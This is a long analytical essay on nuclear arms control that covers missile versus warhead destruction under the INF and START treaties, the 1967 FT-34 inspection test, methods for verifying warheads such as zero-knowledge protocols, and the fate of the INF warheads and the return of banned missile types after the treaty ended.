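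The bombers reverse the result because they give the country more places for warheads than it has warheads. It can destroy 100 missiles, move their warheads to the bombers and still deliver as many warheads as before. Its force shrinks only if it destroys warheads.

The argument also weakens if missiles are quick to rebuild. Suppose the country that has only missiles has destroyed 100 of them, and can replace them in one year but needs three years to make 300 warheads. If it kept its warheads, it could be back to a force of 600 after a year. If it had also cut its warheads to 300, it would need three years, because it would have to wait for the new warheads.

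For the INF Treaty, the case for destroying missiles is fairly strong. The production ban and the inspectors at Votkinsk made rebuilding hard to hide, and Carlucci was probably right that Soviet engineers could not move an SS-20 warhead to another missile without further work. The weak point was the variety of other delivery vehicles. The Federation of American Scientists warned that recycled warheads could arm cruise missiles launched from aircraft and ships. Nitze accepted that the Soviet Union could aim its long-range missiles at the targets the SS-20s had covered, though he thought this would waste expensive missiles.

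The case for leaving warheads out was weaker for START, because some missiles would remain in service with fewer warheads than they could carry. In 1992 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill, excerpted in the record of the Senate Armed Services Committee, that urged the president to negotiate controls on warheads, partly to prevent their "rapid redeployment" on those missiles.

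## Could the destruction of warheads have been verified?

In the summer of 1967, the United States rehearsed destroying nuclear weapons under inspection at its own plants, with American officers playing the foreign inspectors. It had offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000, and in 1965 it had proposed that both countries obtain the material by destroying weapons under observation. Officials ran the rehearsal, Field Test FT-34, to find out how many secrets such a demonstration would reveal and whether it would convince anyone.

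According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the final report on the test, workers processed 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. The inspectors examined them at Pantex but did not see them taken apart. They then followed the plutonium to Rocky Flats in Colorado, the uranium to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the casings and other non-nuclear parts to Paducah in Kentucky.

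The 26 inspectors worked in teams of two or four. They had to call each weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. Meanwhile, specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, noted every secret the inspectors could have seen.

| Access | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Classified items revealed | Correct calls | Fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
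| Level 1 | Look at the outside, measure it and check its weight | 34 | 49% | 3% |
| Level 2 | Also look through open access doors and use a Geiger counter | 41 | 68% | 40% |
| Level 3 | Also take photographs, detect neutrons and identify radioactive materials | 60 | 75% | 53% |
| Level 4 | Also study X-ray plates | 112 | 81% | 62% |

Better access made the inspectors more accurate but also exposed more secrets. With repeats removed, the number of secrets exposed during the whole exercise, including the plant tours, rose from 33 at the lowest level of access to 60 at the highest. Most of the jump at level 4 came from the X-ray plates.

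The overall accuracy figures overstate the inspectors' skill. An inspector who called all 72 weapons real would have been right 56 percent of the time, more often than the teams at level 1. Those teams recognised almost none of the fakes and wrongly rejected 15 percent of the real weapons. The agency thought many of their judgements were guesses.

The results also depended on how good the fakes were, and a country trying to keep its arsenal might build better ones. The designers had built one kind to be exposed at level 2, one at level 3 and one at level 4. They had built a fourth kind, based on a training warhead for the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass even an X-ray, so a perfect inspector at level 4 would have missed a quarter of the fakes.

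Inspectors learned some secrets from indirect evidence. Empty shipping containers were enough for them to work out the size of the plutonium cores and that some weapons used tritium gas to boost the explosion. They could also work out the frequency of the radar that triggered one weapon by measuring an antenna on its casing. One team collected a speck of radioactive material from a work area that staff had already cleaned, and the speck's composition was classified too.

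The organisers had not tried to hide any of this. The agency estimated that a specially built plant, with general-purpose tools, masked casings and blended uranium, would cut the number of secrets exposed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one. At the highest level, it would still expose 59. Such a plant could therefore protect nearly all the secrets, but only at the lowest level of access, where inspectors were mostly guessing.

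### Doctored samples and missing weight

The inspectors did worst in the laboratories, where they had to check the purity and composition of the recovered plutonium and uranium on equipment the host controlled. The host's staff falsified 187 of the 504 sample operations, and the inspectors caught 7 of those falsifications.

At Oak Ridge, staff adjusted a mass spectrometer (which measures the proportions of different isotopes) by remote control so that it showed 2 percent too much uranium-235. At Rocky Flats, a technician substituted a chemical while the inspectors watched. The inspectors detected seven falsifications, most of them after an equipment fault or a staff mistake. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of them that part of a spectrometer had been changed overnight. A later team of three professional scientists detected none of the 12 falsified operations it faced.

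Specialists thought a host could overstate the uranium-235 by about 5 percent before skilled analysts noticed. That would have hidden a shortfall of about 1,900 kilograms, enough for dozens of weapons, in the 40,000 kilograms proposed for the Soviet Union. The agency recommended that inspectors use a laboratory they completely controlled.

Weighing everything that went in and came out did not help the inspectors much. In the worst case, their weights for one batch of weapons going in and coming out differed by 800 pounds. That was only about 3 percent of the batch's weight, but it equalled 93 percent of the weight of all the fissile material recovered from it.

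The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that to verify destruction with reasonable certainty, "inspectors must be allowed complete access to the entire destruction process". The field test had not tried such access. In a paper exercise afterwards, teams from the weapons laboratories received the information that complete access would provide, and they identified every weapon correctly. But specialists also scored how valuable the information exposed by each method would be to a foreign country. Complete access scored about 445 points, compared with 97 for X-rays and 9 for a look at the outside.

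The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's staff had doubted the value of the test from the start. In a memo filed as *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), they wrote that X-rays had revealed a great deal of design information without assuring anyone that the weapons were real. They thought only "firing the devices" would settle that. They also reported that the government considered it "immaterial" whether the weapons were real, as long as the agreed amount of fissile material left the military stock.

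That position makes sense if both countries have stopped producing fissile material, as the American proposal required, because a country that filled fake weapons with real plutonium would still lose the plutonium. But it would keep its existing warheads, so the argument does not help if the aim is to reduce the number of warheads ready for use.

The test therefore suggested that inspections of fissile material could work, given a special plant, blended uranium and a laboratory run by the inspectors. Inspecting warheads, however, still meant choosing between protecting secrets and being confident in the result. One of the first instruments intended to avoid that choice was still only a proposal from Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1988, the year after the INF Treaty was signed.

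### Is there plutonium, and does it match?

Later instruments have mostly used one of two approaches. Attribute checks test whether an object has certain properties that a warhead should have, and template checks test whether its radiation matches that of an object the inspectors already trust. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* reviews the systems several countries have built.

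One attribute system, the AVNG, came from Russian weapons scientists working with support from two American laboratories. It asks three things:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is there more than 2 kilograms of it?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as expected of weapons plutonium?

In June 2009, the scientists demonstrated it to a Russian and American audience at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre, using several kilograms of real plutonium.

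An attribute check needs no trusted warhead for comparison, and inspectors can test the instrument on unclassified samples. But an object can have all the listed properties without being a warhead. A 2.1-kilogram lump of weapons plutonium would pass all three AVNG tests.

The threshold also gives an owner a way to keep some of the plutonium. The United States has declassified the statement that, hypothetically, 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough for one nuclear explosive device. Suppose a warhead contains that much, and its owner submits a 2.1-kilogram lump in its place. The owner keeps 1.9 kilograms each time, and after three substitutions has 5.7 kilograms, more than enough for another device. A higher threshold would let the owner keep less, but genuine warheads with less plutonium might then fail.

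Each additional test, such as checking whether the plutonium is symmetrical or whether high explosive is present, makes a convincing fake harder to build. But inspectors do not know what else is in the container, and other materials can absorb or alter the radiation they are trying to measure. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, assess the available techniques with this difficulty in mind. Uranium-235 is a particular problem because its low-energy gamma rays are easy to block. In 1967, ordinary weapon parts obscured some of the inspectors' gamma readings at Pantex.

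A template check avoids the threshold. The instrument records a radiation "fingerprint" from a reference warhead and compares later objects with it. The fingerprint used by Sandia National Laboratories' Trusted Radiation Identification System is just 16 numbers, each for a different range of gamma-ray energies (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). Staff at Pantex have used a predecessor of this system since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers. That is good evidence that templates can tell real components apart, but weaker evidence that they can detect a deliberate fake, since the staff were checking their own country's stock.

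The comparison then depends on the reference warhead being real. If the host supplies a fake, a hundred identical fakes will match it. The usual solution is for inspectors to pick the reference at random from missiles on duty, because a country that put fakes there would weaken its own deterrent. The fingerprint is also secret, so the two sides have to store it where neither can copy or alter it. Glaser and colleagues propose templates that could be public, and cite experiments suggesting that this kind of matching can work without revealing classified information.

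Yan and Glaser find that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attribute checks. Attribute checks are more useful when the objects are of different types, and the two methods can be combined.

### Who builds the instrument?

Both approaches usually need an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and shows the inspector only a yes or no. Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that both sides have to trust this device. The host needs to know that it does not leak secrets, and the inspector needs to know that the answer is genuine.

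If the host builds the device, it could include a hidden switch that makes every result positive, much as Oak Ridge staff adjusted the spectrometer in 1967. If the inspecting country builds it, the device could secretly store the measurements. Joint construction helps only if each side can check what the other contributed, but a modern chip has millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

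Several teams have tried to make this easier. American designers bought commercial parts without telling the sellers what they were for, and chose among them at random. British and Norwegian researchers designed a barrier together and tested it on a mock bomb containing cobalt and sodium sources, so that Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, could take part without seeing a secret object. Kütt and Glaser used 1980s computer hardware, whose parts are larger and whose makers are very unlikely to have planned for a warhead inspection decades later.

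*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) replaces the computer with a circuit of about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or take apart. The detector's raw signal passes through only 15 of them.

The test sent pulses of neutrons through uranium plates and timed their arrival at a detector two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. The circuit counted neutrons in only two time windows. The first was 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse, when absorption by uranium-235 should have lowered the count. The second was 95 to 105 microseconds after the pulse, when neither uranium isotope has a strong effect.

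The ratio of the first count to the second was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead component, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference of 0.110 is about six times the combined uncertainty of 0.018. An extra uranium foil, whose thickness an inspector would not know, hid how much uranium was in the plate. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) had earlier shown that such a foil could work.

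The result is encouraging, but depleted uranium is an easy fake to catch because it contains so little uranium-235. The team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium, or on an object made of the right materials in the wrong shape. The detector, cables and power supply also need checking, which the team has left for later.

So that the host can trust the equipment, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspecting country supply several identical copies. The host takes apart all but two, and the sides use the remaining pair. With n copies, they put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies. This is the chance that, if two copies were doctored, they are the two left intact. If the inspecting country doctored only one of the ten, that copy would have a one in five chance of being used, and one might be enough to leak secrets. The host would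 therefore want more copies than the formula suggests, or a way to examine the remaining pair afterwards.

### How the zero-knowledge method works

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret at all. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

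The method uses bubble detectors, small tubes in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. They contain no electronics. The steps, set out in Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, are roughly these:

1. Inspectors choose a reference warhead at random from a deployment site. The reference and the warhead to be tested go into sealed containers.
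2. The two sides agree on a total bubble count, N, that every detector should show at the end. Here N is 5,000.
3. The inspectors announce how they want the containers turned and where they want the detectors.
4. The host, who knows the design, calculates how many bubbles each detector will gain. If the figure for one position is 1,800, the host secretly preloads the detectors for that position with 3,200.
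5. The host offers the detectors in pairs. The inspectors choose which of each pair goes behind the reference and which behind the test item.
6. A neutron source irradiates both items, and the inspectors count the bubbles.

If both items are genuine, each detector ends up at about 5,000. The inspectors knew that number beforehand, so it gives them no information about the warhead.

The inspectors' choice in step 5 makes it hard for the host to hide a fake by adjusting the preloads. Suppose the fake lets through enough neutrons to make 2,100 bubbles at a position where a real warhead gives 1,800. The host could preload one detector with 2,900 for the fake and the other with 3,200 for the reference. Both detectors reach 5,000 if the inspectors place them as the host hopes, but if the inspectors swap them, the fake's detector reaches 5,300 and the reference's only 4,700. The host has an even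 chance of passing one round, but about a 3 percent chance of passing five in a row.

Bubble counts vary by chance, even for identical objects. They follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. For N = 5,000, the standard deviation is about 71, so roughly 95 percent of detectors behind a genuine item should show between 4,860 and 5,140 bubbles. A count of 5,300 is more than four standard deviations above the expected total, which would rarely happen by chance.

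A smaller change, such as an extra 50 bubbles, might not show up in a single detector because it is less than one standard deviation. But if 100 detectors each gain 50 on average, their mean rises to 5,050, while the standard deviation of that mean is about 7, so the inspectors would easily notice. If a host removed material from one small area, fewer detectors would change, and the inspectors would need more detectors or a longer measurement to find it.

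The preload must also vary randomly. If the host put exactly 3,200 bubbles in every detector for the same position, only the 1,800 added during the inspection would vary. Their standard deviation would be about 42 instead of 71, and an inspector who repeated the measurement could use the spread to work out the secret number. With the right random variation in the preload, the standard deviation is about 71 whatever the warhead contains.

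The three researchers simulated a 19-centimetre test object with rings of tungsten and other non-nuclear materials. They first replaced all the tungsten with lead, which let more neutrons through and raised the counts. With N at 1,000, their best test needed about 60 to 65 detectors to miss the substitution less than 1 percent of the time. It also rejected 5 percent of valid items, which inspectors would have to test again. For the 2014 paper, they raised N to 5,000 and simulated a subtler fake, with 543 grams of tungsten, or 7 percent of the total, missing from one ring. Glaser and Goldston (2015) present the results in the slides *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

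Secrecy depends on the host using matching objects and positioning them correctly. If a genuine warhead sits slightly out of line, the counts will differ from 5,000 and may reveal something about its shape. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film, so that the host can check the detectors for leaked information but cannot change the results unnoticed.

The method also needs a genuine warhead as a reference, because nobody keeps a recording of its radiation. The two sides would have to protect that warhead between measurements, which Yan and Glaser list among the challenges of template checks.

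### Experiments since 2016

In the first laboratory test, in 2016, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used bubble detectors to tell whether two objects were identical without revealing what they were (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*). The objects were arrangements of 5-centimetre steel and aluminium cubes, according to Physics World. The experiment showed that the comparison works with real detectors, but it did not address plutonium, which emits neutrons of its own.

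In the same year, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, proposed a different way to protect the measurement. High-energy X-rays pass through the warhead and then strike a foil whose composition only the host knows. A detector records a single value for each orientation instead of an image. If the values from several random orientations match those from a reference warhead, the inspectors accept the item.

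One such value reveals very little, but many together may reveal more. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) simulated 1,030 measurements of simple spheres with at most three layers, and reconstructed the layers from the numbers alone, even with 1 percent random error added.

The reconstruction was much easier than it would be in a real inspection, because the objects were perfectly round, their centres were known, and the simulation left out the secret foil. The study gives the host a good reason to limit how many measurements inspectors may take, but it does not show that they could defeat the full method.

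Work on verification methods continues in several countries. Kowitt and colleagues mention a 2025 study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines a zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning. They also note that no state has yet tried to confirm that nuclear weapons were dismantled under an arms control agreement with another party, although governments have held talks in which these methods might have been useful.

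### Was the warhead destroyed?

All these instruments help establish that an object is a warhead, but they do not show that it was destroyed. A genuine warhead could pass the test and then be taken out intact through another exit.

Inspectors therefore need to follow the warhead from the test until workers have taken it apart. They can attach seals and tags, as banks and customs officers do. A newer version of Sandia's template system, for example, comes in a sealed case. A tag made of reflective particles identifies the equipment and shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

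Under the plan behind the 1967 test, inspectors would stay outside the fence while workers took the weapons apart. They would first tour the empty building to check that it held no nuclear material. The weapons would then go in, and the inspectors would watch what entered and left the site. Once the parts had come out, they would tour the building again.

Modern instruments would strengthen this plan. Inspectors could authenticate the warhead as it entered the building, then use an attribute or template check to confirm that the container coming out held its plutonium core. Sandia's system recognised both such cores and whole weapons in tests at Pantex. Combined with seals and tours, these checks could give good evidence of dismantlement without inspectors watching the work. The evidence would depend on the quality of the seals and the search of the building, and it would not show what the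 owner did with the core later.

### Are there others?

A country with 1,000 warheads might declare 900 and offer 300 of them for destruction. All 300 could be genuine, and inspectors could follow each one until only parts remained. The 100 undeclared warheads would still be in storage, and no instrument at the dismantlement plant would detect them.

Authentication stops a country from building a secret stock by submitting fakes and hiding the real warheads, but it cannot find warheads that the country never declared. In their slides, Glaser and Goldston describe that problem as very important but leave it outside their project. These methods therefore do little to answer Robert Barker's 1992 objection that inspectors would have no real chance of finding a small hidden object.

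Cryptography can make it harder for a country to change a declaration later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a digital "passport" for each warhead. Whenever a country moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, it issues a commitment, a string of characters that locks in the new database entry without revealing it. Each commitment links to the previous one, so the country cannot rewrite the warhead's history without being detected.

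With each update, the country also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules, such as a ban on moving warheads to undeclared sites. The other side can later ask to see selected entries and check them against the commitments. The system combines American and Russian cryptographic standards so that it stays secure even if one of them is broken. Developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

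The commitments prove that an entry has not changed since the country made it, but not that it was true to begin with. A warhead missing from the database also has no passport to check. Perry and Zhukov reply that both countries need accurate records for their own safety, and that keeping a false set would be risky because foreign intelligence might notice inconsistencies.

That is a reasonable argument against falsifying the records of a whole arsenal. It is less convincing for a hundred warheads in a single guarded depot, which a small staff could track on a separate list. The system would still help inspectors. If a country had committed itself to the contents of every declared storage site, inspectors could choose a site at random, ask to see its entries and count the warheads there. An extra warhead would show that the declaration was false, but this check would not find warheads kept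 at an undeclared site.

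## What became of the INF warheads, and did the banned missiles return?

The United States rebuilt one type of INF missile warhead as bombs, and some of those almost certainly went back to Europe. It stored another type for nearly two decades before starting to dismantle it. What happened to the Soviet warheads is much less clear.

Missiles of the banned class also came back, but more slowly. Russia deployed a new one in December 2016, 25 years after the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20. The United States tested one in August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended.

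### The Pershing II warhead became a bomb

The Pershing II carried the W85 warhead, which the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had derived from the B61 bomb, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. That made the warhead fairly easy to convert into a bomb. Engineers began work on the conversion in the spring of 1989, and production of the new bomb, the B61-10, ran from mid-1990 to September 1991. The United States finished destroying the Pershing IIs by May 1991, according to Brookings' *Pershing II Missile Test Launch*, so it began making the bombs before it had destroyed the last of the missiles.

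The first bombs appeared about two and a half years after the treaty was signed, and the engineering took little more than a year of that. Defense Secretary Carlucci had told senators that moving an SS-20 warhead to another missile would take some redesign and testing. Converting the W85 was probably easier, since it had been derived from the same family of bombs. The missile warhead and the bomb both had yields of 0.3 to 80 kilotons, which suggests that the nuclear part hardly changed.

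Sources disagree about how many W85 warheads were built. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says 120, while another common figure is 215. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) counts 208 B61-10 bombs in the American stockpile, and the Los Alamos Study Group (2010), a disarmament group, used an estimate of 206 for 2007. If each of these bombs contains a W85, 120 is far too low. Brookings lists 120 Pershing IIs as deployed in Germany, so someone may have confused the number of deployed missiles with the number of warheads built. The United States destroyed 234 Pershing IIs, which fits a total of a little over 200 warheads much better.

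Brookings states without qualification that the converted warheads returned to Europe. Kristensen, who has tracked nuclear arsenals for decades, estimates that the United States had about 480 bombs at eight bases in six European countries in 2005, but says only that these "probably" included the B61-10.

His own figures support a firmer answer, that at least 80 of the 480 bombs in Europe were B61-10s. He treats all 480 as active bombs of three types, and the United States had only 200 active bombs of each of the other two. The figures are estimates, but they would have to be far off for there to have been no B61-10s in Europe.

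The bombs were stored in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. Inspectors sometimes visited these shelters under a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Before letting them in, their hosts lowered and locked the vault and covered its control panels. Inspectors counting aircraft may therefore have stood a few metres above a former Pershing II warhead.

The B61-10 then gradually went out of use. The estimate for 2007 listed none as active. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, listed the bomb in the inactive stockpile in 2016, and Defence Blog's *Pentagon maintains a stockpile of nearly 150 nuclear bombs at European bases* dates its retirement to September 2016. By then, the W85's nuclear parts had stayed in the stockpile for 25 years after the last Pershing II was destroyed.

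On the day the INF Treaty was signed, Robert Alvarez of the Environmental Policy Institute had warned in the Los Angeles Times that material from the INF missiles, and later from strategic ones, would give the Pentagon wide freedom to build weapons that neither treaty covered. The B61-10 was such a weapon, because the INF Treaty did not limit bombs and START I did not limit the fighter aircraft that carried this one.

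### The cruise missile warhead stayed in storage

The American ground-launched cruise missile carried a different warhead, the W84. The factory finished the last of them in January 1988, a month after the two leaders signed the treaty banning the missile. Counts of the W84 also differ, with Kristensen giving about 400 and the Nuclear Weapon Archive 300 to 350.

The Air Force had planned to keep some W84s in vaults at six bases in four European countries, but the treaty made those plans unnecessary, and the warheads went into military warehouses in the United States. The government formally retired them in 2006 and 2007, and workers at Pantex began taking them apart around 2010. About 380 were then waiting to be dismantled, according to Kristensen.

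Kristensen considers the W84 probably the safest warhead the United States ever made. Its high explosive resists going off in an accident and its plutonium core can withstand fire, which made its parts worth keeping. A 2010 policy let designers use nuclear components from one type of warhead in another. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told Kristensen that they would assess the W84's components for reuse and that it was too early to assume the components were scrap.

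Reuse of this kind is now routine. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) describes new American warheads as depending on critical components from older ones. The new B61-12 bomb, for example, uses a modified version of the B61-4's nuclear package. The survey also estimates that about 1,342 retired American warheads are intact and waiting to be dismantled.

The Nuclear Weapon Archive still wrongly lists the W84 as an inactive reserve weapon. The agency's own announcement of the dismantlement contained the same error, which officials promised Kristensen they would correct. Since even the agency that owns the warheads got their status wrong, outsiders should be cautious about what they infer from such lists.

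A third American warhead, the W50, dated from the 1960s and armed the older Pershing IA. The United States had retired all its W50s by April 1991.

### What is known of the SS-20 warheads

The SS-20 could carry either three 150-kiloton warheads or a single one-megaton warhead, according to CSIS's *RSD-10 Pioneer (SS-20)*. The Soviet Union eliminated 654 of the missiles, which would have had 1,962 warheads if each carried three. The real number was probably lower, because many of the missiles were spares, and the Senate committee staff's estimate of 1,667 front-line Soviet warheads covered all types, not just the SS-20.

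Analysts cannot trace any named Soviet weapon back to a destroyed missile, as they can with the B61-10. There is also no public account of the SS-20 warheads being dismantled as a group.

Timing is the best clue to what happened to the SS-20 warheads. Bukharin, a specialist on the Russian nuclear complex, dates the start of large-scale dismantling of obsolete Soviet warheads to the late 1980s, when crews were removing the warheads from the SS-20s. Some of those warheads may well have gone to the dismantlement plants. Soviet warheads also had shorter working lives than American ones, often put at 10 to 15 years, so few SS-20 warheads could have stayed usable into the 2000s without rebuilding. Some could still have been reused before then, and this evidence doesn't show what happened to their plutonium and uranium.

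A photo caption in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists describes two SS-20 "warhead sections" that a crew destroyed in front of American inspectors in May 1991. These sections were the front ends of the missiles, and the re-entry vehicles inside them were empty. A reader who did not know the elimination protocol could easily take the caption as proof that the inspectors had watched nuclear warheads being destroyed.

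### How Russia built a banned missile

The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, and it let countries test sea- or air-launched missiles of the same range from a fixed stand on land.

American intelligence concluded that Russia had used this exception to develop a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* summarises what Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, disclosed in November 2018. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, as if it were a legal short-range weapon. Each test could appear legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

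According to Coats, the secret work began by about the mid-2000s and the flight tests were complete by 2015. On-site inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016 and kept one unit at Kapustin Yar, the test range where Soviet crews had blown up most of the SS-20s.

US officials noticed worrying activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and made a public accusation in 2014. Russia first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but insisted that it had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range.

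The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without result. In January 2019 Russia displayed the canister of the 9M729 missile and said that the missile was longer than a similar legal one only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American officials did not attend, arguing, reasonably, that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister. The United States demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers, suspended its participation in the treaty on 2 February 2019 and withdrew six months later.

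The American case against Russia rested largely on secret evidence. Classified briefings persuaded the NATO allies, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), but the public had little evidence for judging between the American accusation and Russia's denial.

Better evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a Ukrainian official said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and twice in 2022. A military source said one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the range Russia had admitted.

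Ukraine is a party to the war, and the source was anonymous. But Reuters examined photographs of debris marked "9M729" from a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, and the missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis said the parts looked like those of a 9M729. Russia could have extended the missile's range after 2019, so the debris does not strictly prove the old accusation, but it makes the Russian account very hard to believe.

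### Sixteen days after the treaty

On 18 August 2019 the United States launched a cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, off California, that flew more than 500 kilometres. It was a version of the Tomahawk, which the Navy had been firing from ships and submarines since the 1980s. Under the treaty, the United States had destroyed 443 ground-launched Tomahawks, which were carried on trucks, but kept the sea-launched version.

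The launcher was a version of the Mk 41, a naval launcher that the United States also uses at a missile defence site in Romania. Russia had complained for years that the Romanian launchers could fire banned cruise missiles, and in January 2019 it had offered to show the 9M729 in return for proof that they could not. The Pentagon said after the test that the Romanian system was different, but the test showed that a Mk 41 on land could launch a Tomahawk.

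The work took much longer than the gap of sixteen days. The treaty banned flight tests and production but not all research, and in December 2017 the Trump administration announced that it would begin studying ground-launched missiles within those limits. The first flight came 20 months after that announcement, which is still quick for a missile.

Putting one into service took longer. In April 2024 the US Army sent Typhon, a trailer-mounted launcher that can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. Asia was a natural place for it, since President Trump had cited China's missiles as one reason for leaving the treaty.

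Russia's next missile of this range, the Oreshnik, was ballistic, like the SS-20. Russia fired it at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. The Pentagon described it as based on the RS-26, which Russia had developed during the treaty years as an intercontinental missile. In December 2025 President Lukashenko announced that Oreshniks had arrived in Belarus.

| Starting point | What followed | Interval |
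|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty signed, December 1987 | Production of B61-10 bombs, mid-1990 | About 2½ years |
| Work on the 9M729 begins, mid-2000s | Deployment, December 2016 | About 11 years |
| American research begins, December 2017 | First test flight, 18 August 2019 | 20 months |
| Treaty ends, 2 August 2019 | The same test flight | 16 days |
| Treaty ends | Typhon in the Philippines, April 2024 | 4 years and 8 months |
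| Treaty ends | First use of the Oreshnik, November 2024 | 5 years and 3 months |
| Russia drops its limits on deployment, 4 August 2025 | First 9M729 strike of that summer, 21 August 2025 | 17 days |

The two shortest intervals reflect political decisions, since in both cases the missile already existed. After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy missiles of this range, although Western governments said it had already done so. When Russia dropped the promise, it already had missiles it could fire.

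Designs the treaty permitted saved time. The United States had the Tomahawk, and Russia had the Kalibr, a sea-launched cruise missile that many Western analysts consider a close relative of the 9M729. The Warsaw Institute, a Polish think tank, points out that Russia had put Kalibrs on ships in the Baltic and Black Seas while the treaty was still in force.

A new design can take much longer to field than an adapted one. Dark Eagle, a new American hypersonic missile, is the closest thing to a successor to the Pershing II. The first unit due to receive it was still waiting for missiles in mid-2025, nearly six years after the treaty ended. The 9M729 is a partial exception to this pattern, because it took about 11 years even though Russia already had related missiles at sea. Secrecy may explain some of that delay, since Russia had to disguise its tests.

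### What did the ban achieve?

For about 25 years, neither country deployed ground-launched missiles of this range in Europe. This mattered because the same nuclear device was less suited to a surprise attack in a bomb than in a missile. A Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes of launch, and both sides moved their missiles on trucks, which made them hard to find. A fighter carrying the device in a B61-10 bomb needed much longer, had to take off from a known airfield and could be shot down on the way.

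The United States also made less use of ships and aircraft for nuclear weapons than the Federation of American Scientists had feared. According to Podvig's *Nuclear Weapons in Europe after the INF Treaty*, it took nuclear weapons off its surface ships in 1991 and nuclear cruise missiles off its attack submarines in 1994. It later cut its bombs in Europe to about 150. Podvig describes the role of the nuclear weapons that remained there as "largely political". But these cuts came from separate decisions after the Cold War, and the INF Treaty would have allowed increases instead.

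The critics were right about the warheads, since the W85 was back in service before the missile eliminations were over. Destroying the old missiles also did little to slow the return of the class, because by 2019 a Pershing II or an SS-20 would have been more than thirty years old. It was the ban on testing and producing new missiles that held the two countries back, for as long as both kept to it.

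Enforcement turned out to be a bigger problem than detection. Paul Nitze had wanted the United States to be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, and with the 9M729 it had about eight years between the first warning signs and deployment. In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis judged that the missile gave Russia no "significant military advantage", so the violation may not have been significant by Nitze's standard, but it still ended the treaty.

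Russia had no shortage of warheads when the missiles returned. The 9M729 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Podvig puts Russia's stock of warheads for shorter-range weapons at about 2,000. The Tomahawks that Typhon fires are conventional. The United States once had a nuclear warhead built for a ground-launched Tomahawk, the W84, and officials had declined to write off the retired warhead's components as scrap.

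## How quickly could the START forces be enlarged again?

New START limited the warheads on missiles but not those in storage, and many of the missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold. A country can therefore enlarge its force by putting stored warheads back on these missiles, which is called upload. This is much faster than building new missiles or warheads.

The limit depends on how many warheads the country has in reserve and how many free places its missiles have. For each type of missile, the free places are the number of missiles times the difference between what one can carry and what it carries now:

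warheads that can be added = min(R, Σ m × (c − l))

Here R is the reserve, m is the number of missiles of one type, c is the capacity of each missile and l is its present load. Σ means the sum over all types.

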